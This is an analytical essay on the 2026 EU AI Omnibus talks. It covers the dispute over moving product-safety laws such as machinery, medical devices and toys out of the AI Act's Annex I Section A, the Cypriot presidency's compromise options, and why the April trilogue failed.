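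The non-paper's comparison is narrower than promised. Its text also mentions human oversight and hostile attacks on AI, but the table covers only quality management. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the machinery law already addresses risk assessment, reliability and the safety of automated workplaces.

#### Workers, patients and children

The German trade union confederation DGB warned the federal labour minister on 23 March that the transfer would strip protections from workers who share a workplace with robots, according to DIGITALEUROPE. On 6 May, the day before the final agreement, industriAll Europe, a union federation that represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, wrote to Kokalari. In its letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), the federation asked to preserve the protections that apply to high-risk systems.

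In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published after the deal, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) illustrate the worry with a hypothetical forklift that uses AI to detect collisions and brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise them as a person, and the forklift does not brake. It has kept no record that would show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver may well get the blame.

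The AI Act's logging duty is meant for accidents like this. But forklifts are machinery, the only sector where TÜV AI.Lab found any AI requirements, so the critics had a stronger case in other sectors.

Two individuals and 32 organisations, including European federations of hospitals, doctors and consumers, made this case in HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a letter of 8 April about Annex I alone. It cites joint guidance from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group. According to the letter, the guidance accepts that current medical device rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. This is better evidence than the certifiers' count, because it comes from the officials who coordinate the medical device rules.

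Their other example was toys. The 2025 Toy Safety Regulation notes that the AI Act classifies certain toys as high-risk, and the signatories argued that the toy law depends on the AI Act to deal with AI. If toys left Section A, the toy law would lose that support. However, the signatories overstated the effect when they wrote that such toys would lose their high-risk classification. The toys would have kept it, since Article 6(1) covers both sections, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer have applied directly to their makers.

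#### The industry's reply

DIGITALEUROPE answered that TÜV AI.Lab had described the product laws as they stood before the transfer. Afterwards they would contain AI requirements, through Parliament's amendment 75. This is a good reply, but it does not answer everything. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain listed duties that apply to Section A products but not to Section B products:

- quality management
- the duties of importers and of a foreign provider's representative in the EU
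- registration in the EU database
- transparency
- reporting of serious incidents
- surveillance after sale

Registration does not belong on the list, because that duty applies to Annex III uses such as recruitment software. Amendment 75 would have kept providers' duty to be transparent with the companies that use their systems. But it would not have carried over the parts of the AI Act that cover quality management, importers' duties, incident reporting and monitoring after sale, although product laws have some rules of their own on these matters. The objection therefore still applies despite Parliament's safeguard, at least for duties that begin after a product goes on sale.

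The two sides also disagreed about how long the gap would last. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, predicted a gap of five to ten years while the Commission and the standards bodies wrote new rules. DIGITALEUROPE thought any extra delay would be negligible, because delegated acts are quicker than ordinary legislation and the duties were not due to start until August 2028. It also accused the certifiers of defending the work that compulsory certification brings them. The certifiers do have a financial interest, as do the manufacturers who would pay them, but the doctors and hospitals who signed the April letter do not sell certificates.

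By 5 May some critics had taken a harder line. In the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC and three other groups rejected any change to Annex I, "however limited". They wrote that there was no duplication to remove because the product laws were not equivalent to the AI Act. That does not follow, because two laws can overlap on risk management and differ on training data, and a manufacturer would still do some of the same work twice.

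### One rulebook or twelve

Opponents also argued that the transfer would not simplify compliance. According to Bracy, Benifei, who wanted Parliament to look for alternatives with the Council, told reporters that a complete transfer would split the AI Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". A German open letter of 11 March, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), predicted new legal uncertainty and, in the long run, heavier burdens for companies.

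Whether a company would find one AI law simpler depends on what it sells. A firm might make a camera system for spotting people and sell it to makers of robots, lifts and toys. Under Section A, it can build its data checks, logging and testing around one set of AI requirements. If each product law develops its own version, the firm has to follow three, and they may change at different times. A company that only makes robots, however, would prefer the machinery law to contain everything it needs.

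Because both kinds of company exist, neither side could truthfully call its structure simpler for European industry as a whole. The trade associations that backed the transfer mainly represented manufacturers of finished products, who had the most to gain from one law per product.

The consumer groups' complaint that there would be "no common baseline" was reasonable. Parliament's rule that the Commission could not go beyond the AI Act's requirements set only a maximum. DIGITALEUROPE saw it as a safeguard for a common approach, but it would not stop the rules for lifts, for example, from ending up weaker than the Act. The only minimum depended on the word "relevant", which was not defined.

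DIGITALEUROPE's best evidence was Section B itself, which already covered cars and aircraft. It argued that nobody thinks the EU has abandoned a common approach to AI because of that. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain replied that Section B suits a different kind of supervision. In civil aviation, a public authority typically authorises a product before sale. Under most Section A laws, the manufacturer takes full legal responsibility and shows compliance through harmonised standards, with a certification body where the law requires one. DIGITALEUROPE countered that marine equipment is in Section B even though it follows the same template as the Section A laws, so the two sections were never strictly divided by type of supervision.

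The example of cars is weaker evidence than either side wanted, because there were still no AI requirements for vehicles to compare with the AI Act.

### Rights as well as safety

Product safety law mainly covers the risk that a product will injure someone. The AI Act also covers the risk that an AI system will treat people unfairly or infringe other fundamental rights. Critics feared that these additional protections would be lost if product law applied instead.

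On 15 April, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, published an open letter with 41 signatories, including Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. Press reports of the talks often cited it as a letter from more than 40 civil society groups. The signatories called Parliament's changes to Annex I "alarming" and wrote that the changes would undermine the baseline of fundamental rights protection for high-risk medical AI. They also complained that the changes would introduce thirteen delegated acts and so make the law more complicated, though Parliament's text only gave the Commission powers to adopt such acts.

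The letter is good evidence that civil society opposed the transfer, but its signatories also asked the legislators to reject the entire AI Omnibus, most of which the Council wanted to pass. They objected that the Commission had made no impact assessment. They gave the product laws one paragraph and spent more space on other matters, such as the public register of high-risk systems and the powers of the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

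The argument about rights is strongest for medical devices. Suppose software for detecting skin cancer works well on average but misses more tumours on dark skin. A regulator weighing the device's benefits against its risks might accept its average performance. The AI Act's data rules require the provider to look for this kind of bias and address it. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain named algorithmic bias among the problems that no existing sectoral law was designed to address.

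The argument is much weaker for pressure equipment or cableways, where AI is mostly used to assess loads and temperatures, and seldom people. The transfer also would not have affected AI used in hiring, policing or asylum decisions, which Annex III covers. Some unfairness is also a safety defect. If a robot's camera does not recognise a person in a wheelchair, the robot discriminates against that person and may injure them, and a safety inspector has reason to care about both.

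The DGB warned that wider exceptions in the omnibus proposals would create a patchwork and new unequal treatment at work. If the AI Act's duties cover one machine in a factory but not the next, employees' protection depends on which machine they work with.

### Standards already in progress

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs the committee that writes AI standards for the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In a LinkedIn post reported by Casovan, Hallensleben hoped for no structural changes to the high-risk parts of the AI Act, because they "would invalidate some of the foundations we have been working on".

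The committee was writing standards that any provider could use in any sector. One of them, prEN 18286 on quality management, had already reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders comment on a draft. If the product laws moved, the standards bodies would have to start separate projects for them, each with its own mandate and timetable. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain pointed out that the Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus partly because the standards were late, and that Parliament's amendment would delay some of them further.

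Caroli added that the experts had missed their April 2025 deadline and were working to a faster schedule. Many came from the industries that now wanted to leave Section A, and they had brought useful experience. Makers of medical devices, for example, already run quality management systems. Caroli asked why their employers would keep paying for this work if only the providers of Annex III systems would benefit. Caroli also expected the Commission to write most of the detailed rules for products itself, and industry to lose its influence over them as a result.

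A member of the same standards committee, who represents general societal concerns rather than a particular industry, disagreed in a reply printed under Caroli's article. The member argued that once the Commission added AI requirements to a product law, the standards for that product would need updating, and industry would help write the new ones. This seems right, because the product laws would still have relied on harmonised standards after the transfer. DIGITALEUROPE made a similar point and added that sector committees could adapt the general AI standards, which were going to cover only part of the AI Act anyway.

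But the committee member agreed with Caroli that industry's plan would further delay settling how law and standards should treat AI in these products. So the transfer would not have wasted all the work on standards, but manufacturers would have waited longer for standards they could use. The committee member also wondered whether legislators had made a mistake by tying the AI Act so closely to product law, since this had given the standards bodies an arguably too complex task.

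### Companies that had prepared

After the April talks failed, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who also negotiated on the file, told Reuters that European companies that care about safety and "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos", while big technology firms were probably celebrating.

Van Sparrentak was complaining about the failed talks, which left the August deadline in place, but the same point applies to the transfer. A manufacturer that had hired specialists, documented its training data and set up a quality system for AI would have spent money that a slower competitor had saved. If legislators then removed some of those duties, the slower company would have made the better decision, and other companies might conclude that they should wait whenever the EU passes a demanding law.

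Not all of that money would have been wasted, because companies would still have needed their work on data, logging and human oversight under amendment 75. The postponement that both institutions supported also favoured companies that had waited, so the Council could not press this objection very hard.

DIGITALEUROPE drew the opposite conclusion from the timing, writing that if the structure was wrong, a delay alone would leave manufacturers with the same problem in 2027 or 2028. Changing the structure before the duties begin would at least disrupt fewer companies than changing it afterwards.

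## The compromise the Council presidency prepared

Cyprus tried to give manufacturers much of the relief they wanted while leaving all twelve product laws in Section A. It set out this plan in a Council of the EU note dated 17 April 2026 (document 8260/26) and asked the member states' ambassadors for a revised negotiating mandate. The Council restricted the note's circulation, but Table.Media published a copy, and the Austrian Parliament's register lists a document with the same title and date.

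By then, negotiators had agreed on most of the AI Omnibus at technical level and had left five topics for 28 April. These were the product laws, the ban on nudification tools, the powers of the AI Office, the grace period for marking AI-generated content and the deadline for national sandboxes. The two sides disagreed only about dates on the last two. The product laws were harder to settle separately, because other clauses depended on which section the laws were placed in. In Article 2(2), for example, the drafters had left Parliament's twelve new articles on product law in square brackets.

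The presidency offered Parliament a package of five changes, which it believed would meet "most of the concerns" behind the transfer.

### Switching off duplicate duties

The most ambitious change answered the complaint about double regulation. A new paragraph in Article 2 would have let the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for particular AI systems in Section A products, on two conditions:

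- The product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act requirement in question.
- The limit does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The Commission would have specified, by implementing act, which systems benefited and which requirements their providers could skip. If it found that the Machinery Regulation's rules on risk assessment protect workers as well as parts of Article 9 of the AI Act do, it could release the provider of a robot's camera system from those parts. The provider would still have to check its training data under Article 10, because machinery law has no specific rule on data governance.

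The presidency's version was stricter than the clause that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had opposed. It required equivalent protection, whereas that clause required only that two laws share the same objectives. A single Commission decision would have applied across the EU, so national authorities could not have decided separately.

The drawback for manufacturers was that nothing would change until the Commission used its power, and the draft neither required it to do so nor set a deadline. The power also covered only Articles 9 to 15, so the AI Act's rules on quality management and incident reporting would still have applied in full. The presidency told the ambassadors that the mechanism would "achieve the same result" as the transfer in avoiding duplication, but that would be true only if the Commission used it often.

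It is not clear how often the Commission could have used the mechanism. In its summary, the presidency described it as a response to product laws with "similar AI-specific requirements". TÜV AI.Lab had found only a few such requirements, all in machinery law, so on that reading the mechanism would have done almost nothing for lifts or toys. The legal wording is broader, because it compares levels of protection and does not require the product law to mention AI. But the same package included a draft recital under which the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". If that were right, there would have been no duplicate requirements for the Commission to switch off.

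Parliament also had an institutional reason to be wary, because member state experts vote on implementing acts of this kind and Parliament cannot block them. Its own amendment 75 used delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block.

### Guidelines with a deadline

The presidency accepted that companies did not know how the AI Act's provisions for a shared file and shared procedures would work in practice, and so were not using them. It therefore wanted the Commission to publish guidelines on combining the procedures.

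The Council's March mandate had already asked for these guidelines. The presidency added a deadline of 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for products were due to begin. If the Commission met that deadline, companies would have more than the six-month minimum notice Denmark wanted.

### A new definition of "safety component"

Parliament had also complained that the AI Act treats too much harmless AI as high-risk, and it wanted to change the classification rule in Article 6. The presidency proposed changing the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) instead, so that all the conditions would be in one place. This was a concession to Parliament, since the Council's mandate had contained nothing comparable, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

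The original definition covers a component that either performs a safety function or would be dangerous if it failed. The presidency added a clause clarifying that a component performs a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. According to a draft recital, this excludes AI intended solely for purposes like user assistance, automation or convenience.

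The presidency promised that the change would "clearly reduce the number" of high-risk systems. I doubt it, because the second test stayed as it was. Software that times the closing of lift doors to save time would have no safety function under the new clause, but it would still be a safety component because it can injure someone when it goes wrong. The same goes for AI that tunes combustion in a gas appliance. The change would have helped only the makers of systems that someone might mistake for safety functions but that are not meant to prevent harm and could not cause any by failing, and there can't be many such systems.

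The draft recital begins its explanation of "safety function" with the word "First", but no second point follows. The drafters may once have meant to revise the failure test too.

Parliament's amendment 34 would have narrowed the definition more, to cover only AI that a product needs to comply with safety requirements. In August, Ståhl and Romani warned that any further narrowing of the definition could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The presidency's wording would have kept their forklift's AI in that category because it is meant to prevent collisions, but amendment 34 might have removed it if the forklift's ordinary brakes already met the legal requirements.

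### Fewer risks to document

Manufacturers also feared having to assess risks to every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even for a machine part. The presidency proposed a new paragraph in Article 9 that would spare providers from identifying risks "manifestly not posed by the intended purpose" of their systems. It gave the example of machinery, where a safety component may have no meaningful effect on most fundamental rights.

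The provider of the robot's camera system could then ignore the right to asylum, but not so easily privacy, because the camera films workers, or discrimination, because the system might not recognise someone in a wheelchair. It would still have to consider foreseeable misuse and any risks discovered after sale.

The new paragraph was a clarification, since the presidency acknowledged that the AI Act already covered only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A sensible provider would probably have left out the right to asylum anyway, but with the new paragraph it would not have had to worry that an inspector might disagree.

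### The choice of assessment procedure

The last change concerned duplicate conformity assessment. Because Article 6(1) uses third-party assessment to decide whether AI in a product is high-risk, a manufacturer could easily conclude that any product with high-risk AI must go to a notified body. The presidency wanted Article 43(3) to state that the classification "does not affect the choice of the conformity assessment procedure". A machine maker that was allowed to check its own product by following harmonised standards could still do so after adding high-risk AI.

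The Commission's draft guidelines of May were consistent with this. Under the guidelines, a manufacturer cannot change the classification by choosing a different procedure. The presidency's position was that the classification should not affect which procedure the manufacturer chooses.

However, the benefit depended on standards. The original Article 43(3) requires a manufacturer that wants to avoid a notified body in this way to apply standards or common specifications that cover the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. The presidency's draft recital still described manufacturers as relying on harmonised standards to comply with both laws. The right to choose would have been of little use to manufacturers until the AI standards were finished.

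### The package beside Parliament's demand

The table compares the two proposals for the provider of the robot's camera system, except in the last row, which concerns a gas appliance.

| Question | Presidency's package | Parliament's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Which laws must the provider follow? | Machinery law and the AI Act | Machinery law, with AI requirements added |
| How do Articles 9 to 15 apply? | Directly, unless the Commission limits them | Through machinery law, where "relevant" |
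| Does the AI Act's quality management duty apply? | Yes | No |
| Does relief from duplicate duties need a further act? | Yes | No |
| Is combustion AI high-risk if a separate cut-off meets the safety rules? | Yes | Possibly not |

A company that only makes robots would have gained more from Parliament's version, which would have given it one law to follow and fewer duties. The presidency's compromise would have given it clearer instructions for following two laws, a shorter list of risks and the chance of some exemptions later. These changes would have been some help to a small firm whose engineers do their own paperwork, but they fell far short of what Parliament's supporters had asked for.

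A firm that sells camera systems to makers of robots, lifts and toys might have preferred the package, because it could have kept working from one set of AI requirements. The Commission's exemptions would not have helped it much. If the Commission limited Article 9 for machinery but not for lifts, a firm selling the same system for both would still have to meet Article 9 in full.

Makers of medical software would have gained least from the package. According to EU guidance, current medical device rules do not explicitly address AI-specific risks, so it would have been hard to show that those rules already give equivalent protection. Parliament's version would have brought these companies under a single law straight away, with the loss of protection that hospitals and doctors feared.

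### Options A to D

The presidency expected that Parliament might want more. It asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the package and, if so, which of four options they could support as a further step:

- Option A: the package and nothing more.
- Option B: the package, plus changes to Article 40 on standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, would establish how and when AI Act requirements need to complement a product law, with integrated testing procedures.
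- Option C: the package, plus changes to Article 6 that clarify which risks count, particularly for machinery and radio equipment.
- Option D: everything in option C, plus the transfer of some product laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, to Section B.

Table.Media called these "graduated options", which is true of A, C and D. Option B was separate, because neither C nor D included its work on standards. The ambassadors could support more than one option.

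Option B was the closest to the "bridge standards" that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had offered. It would have shown manufacturers which parts of the AI Act add to their sector's product law, sparing them much of the work of comparing the two. But it would have given more work to standards bodies that were already behind schedule.

Besides protecting safety, the Radio Equipment Directive requires devices to use the radio spectrum efficiently and not to disturb other electronics. If a Wi-Fi router uses AI to pick channels with less interference, the AI helps the router comply with the directive, so its maker might worry that the AI counts as a safety component. Option C would have removed this doubt by excluding radio spectrum and electromagnetic compatibility from the assessment. In February, DIGITALEUROPE had asked for machinery and radio equipment to follow medical devices into Section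 B. Option C would have left both in Section A. The presidency presented it as a clarification for machinery too, but the draft wording contains nothing specific to machines.

The option also added a revised version of Parliament's amendment 35 to Article 6. Parliament had excluded functions such as convenience and automation only if their failure "would not directly create risks to health or safety". The presidency's version appears to drop that condition, which would exclude more functions than Parliament's text. The failure test in Article 3(14) would still have covered dangerous systems, but companies would have had to read two provisions together. The presidency had argued against this when it explained why it preferred to change the definition.

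Option D was the only one that would have moved any law. The presidency named the Machinery Regulation only as an example, which left open whether other laws might be moved too.

The presidency's draft wording for options C and D dealt only with the safety component. It did not explain how AI requirements would apply to machines once machinery law was in Section B, a gap Parliament had tried to fill with amendment 75. Even so, option D contained the core of the later settlement. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* reported that the final regulation moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B, an idea Cyprus had put in writing eleven days before the April talks failed.

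### What the ambassadors decided

Coreper discussed the note on 22 April. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026) of the meeting states only that the committee "prepared the forthcoming trilogue" and does not record which option, if any, the ambassadors supported. Coreper did not discuss the AI Omnibus on 27 April, the day before the talks. A lower-level working group had the digital omnibus proposals on its agenda for 24 April, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026), but such groups prepare the ambassadors' decisions and do not set the mandate.

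Press reports suggest that the ambassadors gave Cyprus little room to negotiate. In a working document written before the talks, several countries strongly opposed merging the two sections, according to *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* by Agence Europe, which saw the document. On 23 April, the day after Coreper met, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were "deliberately heading towards an open conflict" with Parliament.

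Taken literally, that would rule out even the new definition of a safety component, which the presidency had presented as a way to reduce the number of high-risk systems. The governments probably did not go that far. On 5 May, Agence Europe listed the concessions that officials had discussed at technical level in the preceding weeks, and several closely match the package. They included limits on the AI Act where a product law protects people equally well, guidance on combining procedures, and fewer high-risk systems in products. Most likely, Cyprus could offer most or all of the package but could not offer to move a law.

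The same article named seven countries that opposed the full transfer: Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary. Together they have a little over a fifth of the EU's population, less than the 35% that a blocking minority in the Council must exceed. They could not have stopped option D alone, even if all seven had opposed it as firmly as the full transfer. But Cyprus needed a majority in favour, and undecided governments did not count towards one.

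Germany's chancellor had called for an exemption for industrial AI three days before Coreper met. At a ministers' meeting in Cyprus on 30 April, after the talks had failed, the German state secretary for digital affairs, Markus Richter, recommended moving "industrial regulation" out of Section A and leaving the rest there, which was close to option D.

On 16 April, Table.Media reported that Parliament's negotiators had set out their arguments in an unofficial paper and considered a new Council proposal on industrial AI insufficient. That proposal was probably an early version of the package, since Cyprus sent its note to the ambassadors the next day. Cyprus therefore went into the talks with an offer that Parliament's negotiators had probably already turned down, and there is no record that it had permission to improve it.

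## The talks of 28 April and why they failed

The meeting on 28 April was the second political trilogue on the AI Omnibus and the last one scheduled. Pliauškaitė recalled in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that there were "high hopes" it would finish the work. The negotiators had moved quickly until then. At the first political trilogue, held on 26 March, shortly after Parliament's plenary vote, they mainly stated their priorities. Officials met many times over the next three weeks and settled most of the text, according to the Council of the European Union's note of 17 April.

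### What was on the agenda

Besides the new start dates, the two sides had agreed on training staff in AI, using sensitive personal data and keeping the duty to register systems that their providers do not consider high-risk, according to MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026). They had also agreed on rules for testing high-risk AI in real-world conditions. Most of these points were technical, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*.

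Five topics remained for the politicians:

| Topic | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Product laws and the "safety component" | Move all twelve laws to Section B and narrow Article 6 | Keep the laws in Section A |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | In favour, if narrowly worded | In favour, if narrowly worded |
| Supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model | National authorities may step in if the AI Office does not act | The AI Office alone |
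| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 February 2027 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | Well before the high-risk duties begin | By 2 December 2027 |

Cyprus asked the ambassadors whether they could move towards Parliament's position on the last three topics. It was probably collecting concessions to trade for keeping the product laws where they were, although it did not link the topics in its note.

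The Next Web reported that both institutions had already agreed on the ban, while Table.Media listed its details as one of the two main disputes that night. Both reports can be right, because the two sides agreed on what to ban but had not finished the wording. A European source told Agence Europe a week later that the positions on the ban, the sandboxes and the AI Office were "not that far apart", so the ban alone is unlikely to have caused the talks to fail.

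### The night in Strasbourg

Foo's Reuters report, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026), says the talks began at 11:00 GMT (1 pm local time) on Tuesday. They broke down at around 2 am, according to a post by Luca Bertuzzi, MLex's chief AI correspondent, which Bracy quotes. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the same time. The talks therefore lasted about thirteen hours. Most reports gave twelve, which is probably rounded or leaves out breaks.

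The talks most likely took place in Strasbourg, although Casovan and heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* place them in Brussels. The Council named Strasbourg as the venue in its note. Parliament also planned a press conference there for 11 am the next day with both co-rapporteurs, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, according to a notice on PubAffairs Bruxelles. "Brussels" is common shorthand for the EU institutions, which may explain the discrepancy.

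The press conference fell through at the last moment, as longform.social's *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026) reported.

Few details of the session are public. The fullest account of how it ended is *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), a press release from the Greens/EFA group in Parliament. According to the Greens, the EPP's rapporteur, Kokalari, delayed for hours, and then Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, proposed a two-week pause. The Greens complained that Virkkunen should have been an honest broker. She comes from the same party family as Kokalari, so the suspicion is understandable. But an honest broker might also suggest a pause at 2 am if neither side was moving. Even if Virkkunen did propose the pause, that does not show that she took the EPP's side.

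Reports also differed on when the talks would resume. Foo's sources expected another round in about two weeks; heise online, citing Politico, reported an indefinite postponement; and Pliauškaitė expected a wait of at least a few more weeks. The negotiators met again on 6 May, eight days later.

### What people said afterwards

An official from the Cypriot presidency told Reuters, "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament." Kokalari said that the negotiators needed more time to finish before the high-risk rules applied, and placed the responsibility on the Council. Table.Media reported that Parliament had criticised the Council's unwillingness to compromise.

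Other members of Parliament's team blamed Kokalari's group, the EPP. Kim van Sparrentak, the Greens' negotiator in the Internal Market committee, called the outcome "a German EPP coup together with the far right at the highest level". Markéta Gregorová, a Pirate Party member who negotiated for the Greens in the Civil Liberties committee, said that the Greens had come to close a deal on banning nudification tools. She added that both the Greens and the Council had shown openness, but that exempting industry mattered more to the EPP "and part of Renew" than anything else. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, accused Chancellor Friedrich Merz of holding the European legislative process hostage.

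Companies and their lobbies reacted differently to the breakdown. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE told Bracy that the delay showed "the democratic process is working as it should" and that industry needed to be heard. DOT Europe, which represents online platforms, called the breakdown a setback and wanted talks to resume quickly. Its reaction does not fit well with van Sparrentak's remark that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne". DIGITALEUROPE wanted the exemption and now had another chance to get it. Platform companies had little to gain from an exemption tied to product laws, and they stood to lose the postponement in the Omnibus.

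Critics of the omnibus also disagreed about the delay. AlgorithmWatch, which thought the package was moving too fast, saw the delay as a chance to improve it. Laura Caroli feared the delay could "torpedo" the omnibus and undermine the work on standards, and said nothing positive could come of it.

### Who was pushing and who was resisting

Foo's sources blamed "some countries and some lawmakers" for insisting on the exemption, while Bertuzzi, Casovan and Pliauškaitė described Parliament pushing for it and the Council resisting. Both accounts can be true, because Foo's sources were talking about individual governments and lawmakers, and the other three were describing the institutions' formal positions.

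Parliament and the Council each negotiated from a single mandate adopted in March, so formally Parliament pushed for the transfer and the Council resisted it. But neither institution was united behind its mandate. Germany wanted an exemption for industrial AI, which Cyprus could not present as the Council's position because it negotiated for all the governments. In Parliament, the EPP and some Renew members wanted the transfer, while the Greens and Brando Benifei, who leads on AI for the Social Democrats, opposed it. *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act*, a summary of Politico's report by the civil society project CADE, accurately describes EPP lawmakers and Germany as being on one side, and other political groups and several countries on the other.

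Chancellor Merz's Christian Democrats belong to the EPP, so if his government could not persuade the Council, it could still hope that its party colleagues in Parliament would hold out for the exemption. Euractiv described a "last-ditch push" by Merz, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*.

But Merz did not speak for the whole German government. On 27 April the Social Democrats in the German parliament, who govern in coalition with him, wrote to their party's members of the European Parliament under the heading "VERY URGENT!". They urged the MEPs to oppose any weakening of the AI Act's common approach, and warned that the changes would leave gaps in protection and favour foreign companies over European ones. According to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, they also argued that exemptions could reduce protection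 for consumers in particular. The largest country behind the exemption was therefore divided, and governments that opposed the exemption had less reason to fear Merz.

Casovan linked the Council's reluctance to sensitive fields such as financial supervision, law enforcement and border management, but none of the twelve product laws in dispute deals with these fields. The remark may concern the separate question of the AI Office's powers. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that both institutions wanted some exceptions to those powers for national authorities.

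### Twelve laws, one law or none

The best-documented reason the talks failed is that Parliament and the Council were far apart. Parliament's amendments moved twelve laws while the Council's mandate moved none, and both texts are public.

That alone does not explain why the talks ended without a deal, since the negotiators could have settled on a number between twelve and none. Cyprus had already described a compromise in option D of its note. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Undergoes Significant Changes* (2026) explains that the May deal moved only machinery. The question is why the negotiators could not reach a compromise like this on 28 April.

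Cyprus probably lacked the ambassadors' permission to accept option D. Oliver Belitz, writing for Conventus Law, reported that the Council was prepared to discuss only technical adjustments. Table.Media's report of 23 April also supports this. After the talks failed, both Casovan and Pliauškaitė expected the Council to agree on a new mandate before the next round. Cyprus would not have needed a new mandate for option D if the ambassadors had already accepted it.

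This explanation rests partly on documents and partly on press reports. The presidency's request to the ambassadors is available in full, but their answer is not. The governments were still divided two days later, when telecommunications ministers met in Cyprus. Germany's Markus Richter argued for moving the industrial laws, while Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, told Agence Europe that Spain favoured simplification but did not want "to go back on the AI Act".

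It is harder to tell how many of the twelve laws Kokalari would have given up. Parliament's negotiators may depart from their mandate if they think a majority will accept the result, so the plenary vote did not oblige them to insist on all twelve. If Kokalari did insist on them all, the EPP deserves much of the blame, but if Kokalari would have settled for machinery alone and Cyprus could not offer it, the Council's mandate was the larger obstacle.

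The second possibility looks somewhat more likely, because Richter was ready to leave the non-industrial laws in Section A and the EPP accepted the transfer of machinery alone nine days after the talks began. But the EPP might have refused the same offer in April, since the failure of the talks and the closer deadline may have changed its mind by May.

### A team that disagreed with its mandate

The two co-rapporteurs led the negotiations for Parliament, together with "shadow rapporteurs", members who follow a file for the other political groups. Several of these negotiators, including McNamara and Benifei, had doubts about the position they had to defend.

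These disagreements are well documented because those involved voiced them publicly under their own names. Their effect on the talks is less certain. A Council negotiator who knew that part of Parliament's team liked the presidency's package had little reason to improve it, and might hope that McNamara, Benifei and the Greens would persuade Kokalari to accept it. Gregorová's statement suggests that the Greens at least were ready to compromise.

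But dropping the transfer would have meant giving up the change the EPP and its German allies cared about most. Kokalari could point to the large plenary majority, and Renew could not be sure that all its members would back a softer line. Parliament may therefore have been too divided either to press its demand convincingly or to drop it. This is an inference from the members' known views, since none of them has described a deadlock in these terms.

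The cancelled press conference fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The meeting ended at 2 am and the two co-rapporteurs had nothing to announce, so they might have stayed away even if they agreed on everything.

### The charge about the far right

The Greens went further and claimed that the EPP and Virkkunen had "found a far right majority" to stall the talks, on orders from Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The EPP holds only about a quarter of the seats in Parliament, so to pass anything it needs partners among the Social Democrats, Renew and the Greens, or among the groups to its right. Casovan noted that many observers were asking whether such an "alternative majority" would form to pass the changes.

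No public record exists of a vote that night. The charge comes from the Greens, who took part in the talks but opposed the exemption. Euractiv, as quoted by Bracy, reported it as the Greens' criticism. Merz's public speeches show what he wanted, but not that he gave orders. The claim about von der Leyen is even odder because, by Casovan's account, the Commission did not support the transfer.

The demand itself did not depend on the far right. The mandate that contained it won 569 votes, far more than the EPP and the groups to its right have together, and Gregorová also blamed part of Renew. But a narrower version of the Greens' claim may still be true. Members who voted for the whole package in March did not necessarily want to risk it over the product laws in April. If most of the centre and left would have accepted the Council's offer, the EPP could keep refusing only because the groups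 to its right agreed with it.

Kokalari's statement after the talks did not address the charge. The EPP had answered a similar accusation in March, after leaked chats suggested that it had coordinated with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) on migration. A spokesperson for EPP leader Manfred Weber said then that AfD members were "irrelevant" to the group's majority, according to Brussels Signal's *What cordon sanitaire?* (2026). Lena Düpont, a German Christian Democrat, argued that support from other groups was not evidence of systematic cooperation.

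Düpont's argument would also work for the AI Omnibus, since a far-right group can support an EPP position without any arrangement between them. But the EPP would hardly have needed an arrangement, because it only had to know that the votes were there. The political arithmetic is therefore plausible, but there is little basis for the word "coup".

### How the August deadline shaped the bargaining

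Both sides wanted the postponement, but it required an agreement on the product laws. Each could therefore hope that the other would give way as 2 August approached.

The Council had the stronger bargaining position on the product laws, because without a deal all twelve would stay in Section A, as its mandate required. Manufacturers would also lose their extra year, so holding out could leave the EPP's industrial supporters worse off than the presidency's package would have.

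Supporters of the transfer in Parliament had other reasons to wait. The August deadline would affect companies with Annex III systems before robot makers. Governments would have to answer to those companies if the law took effect on schedule without the standards in place. Cyprus also wanted a deal before it handed the Council presidency to Ireland at the end of June.

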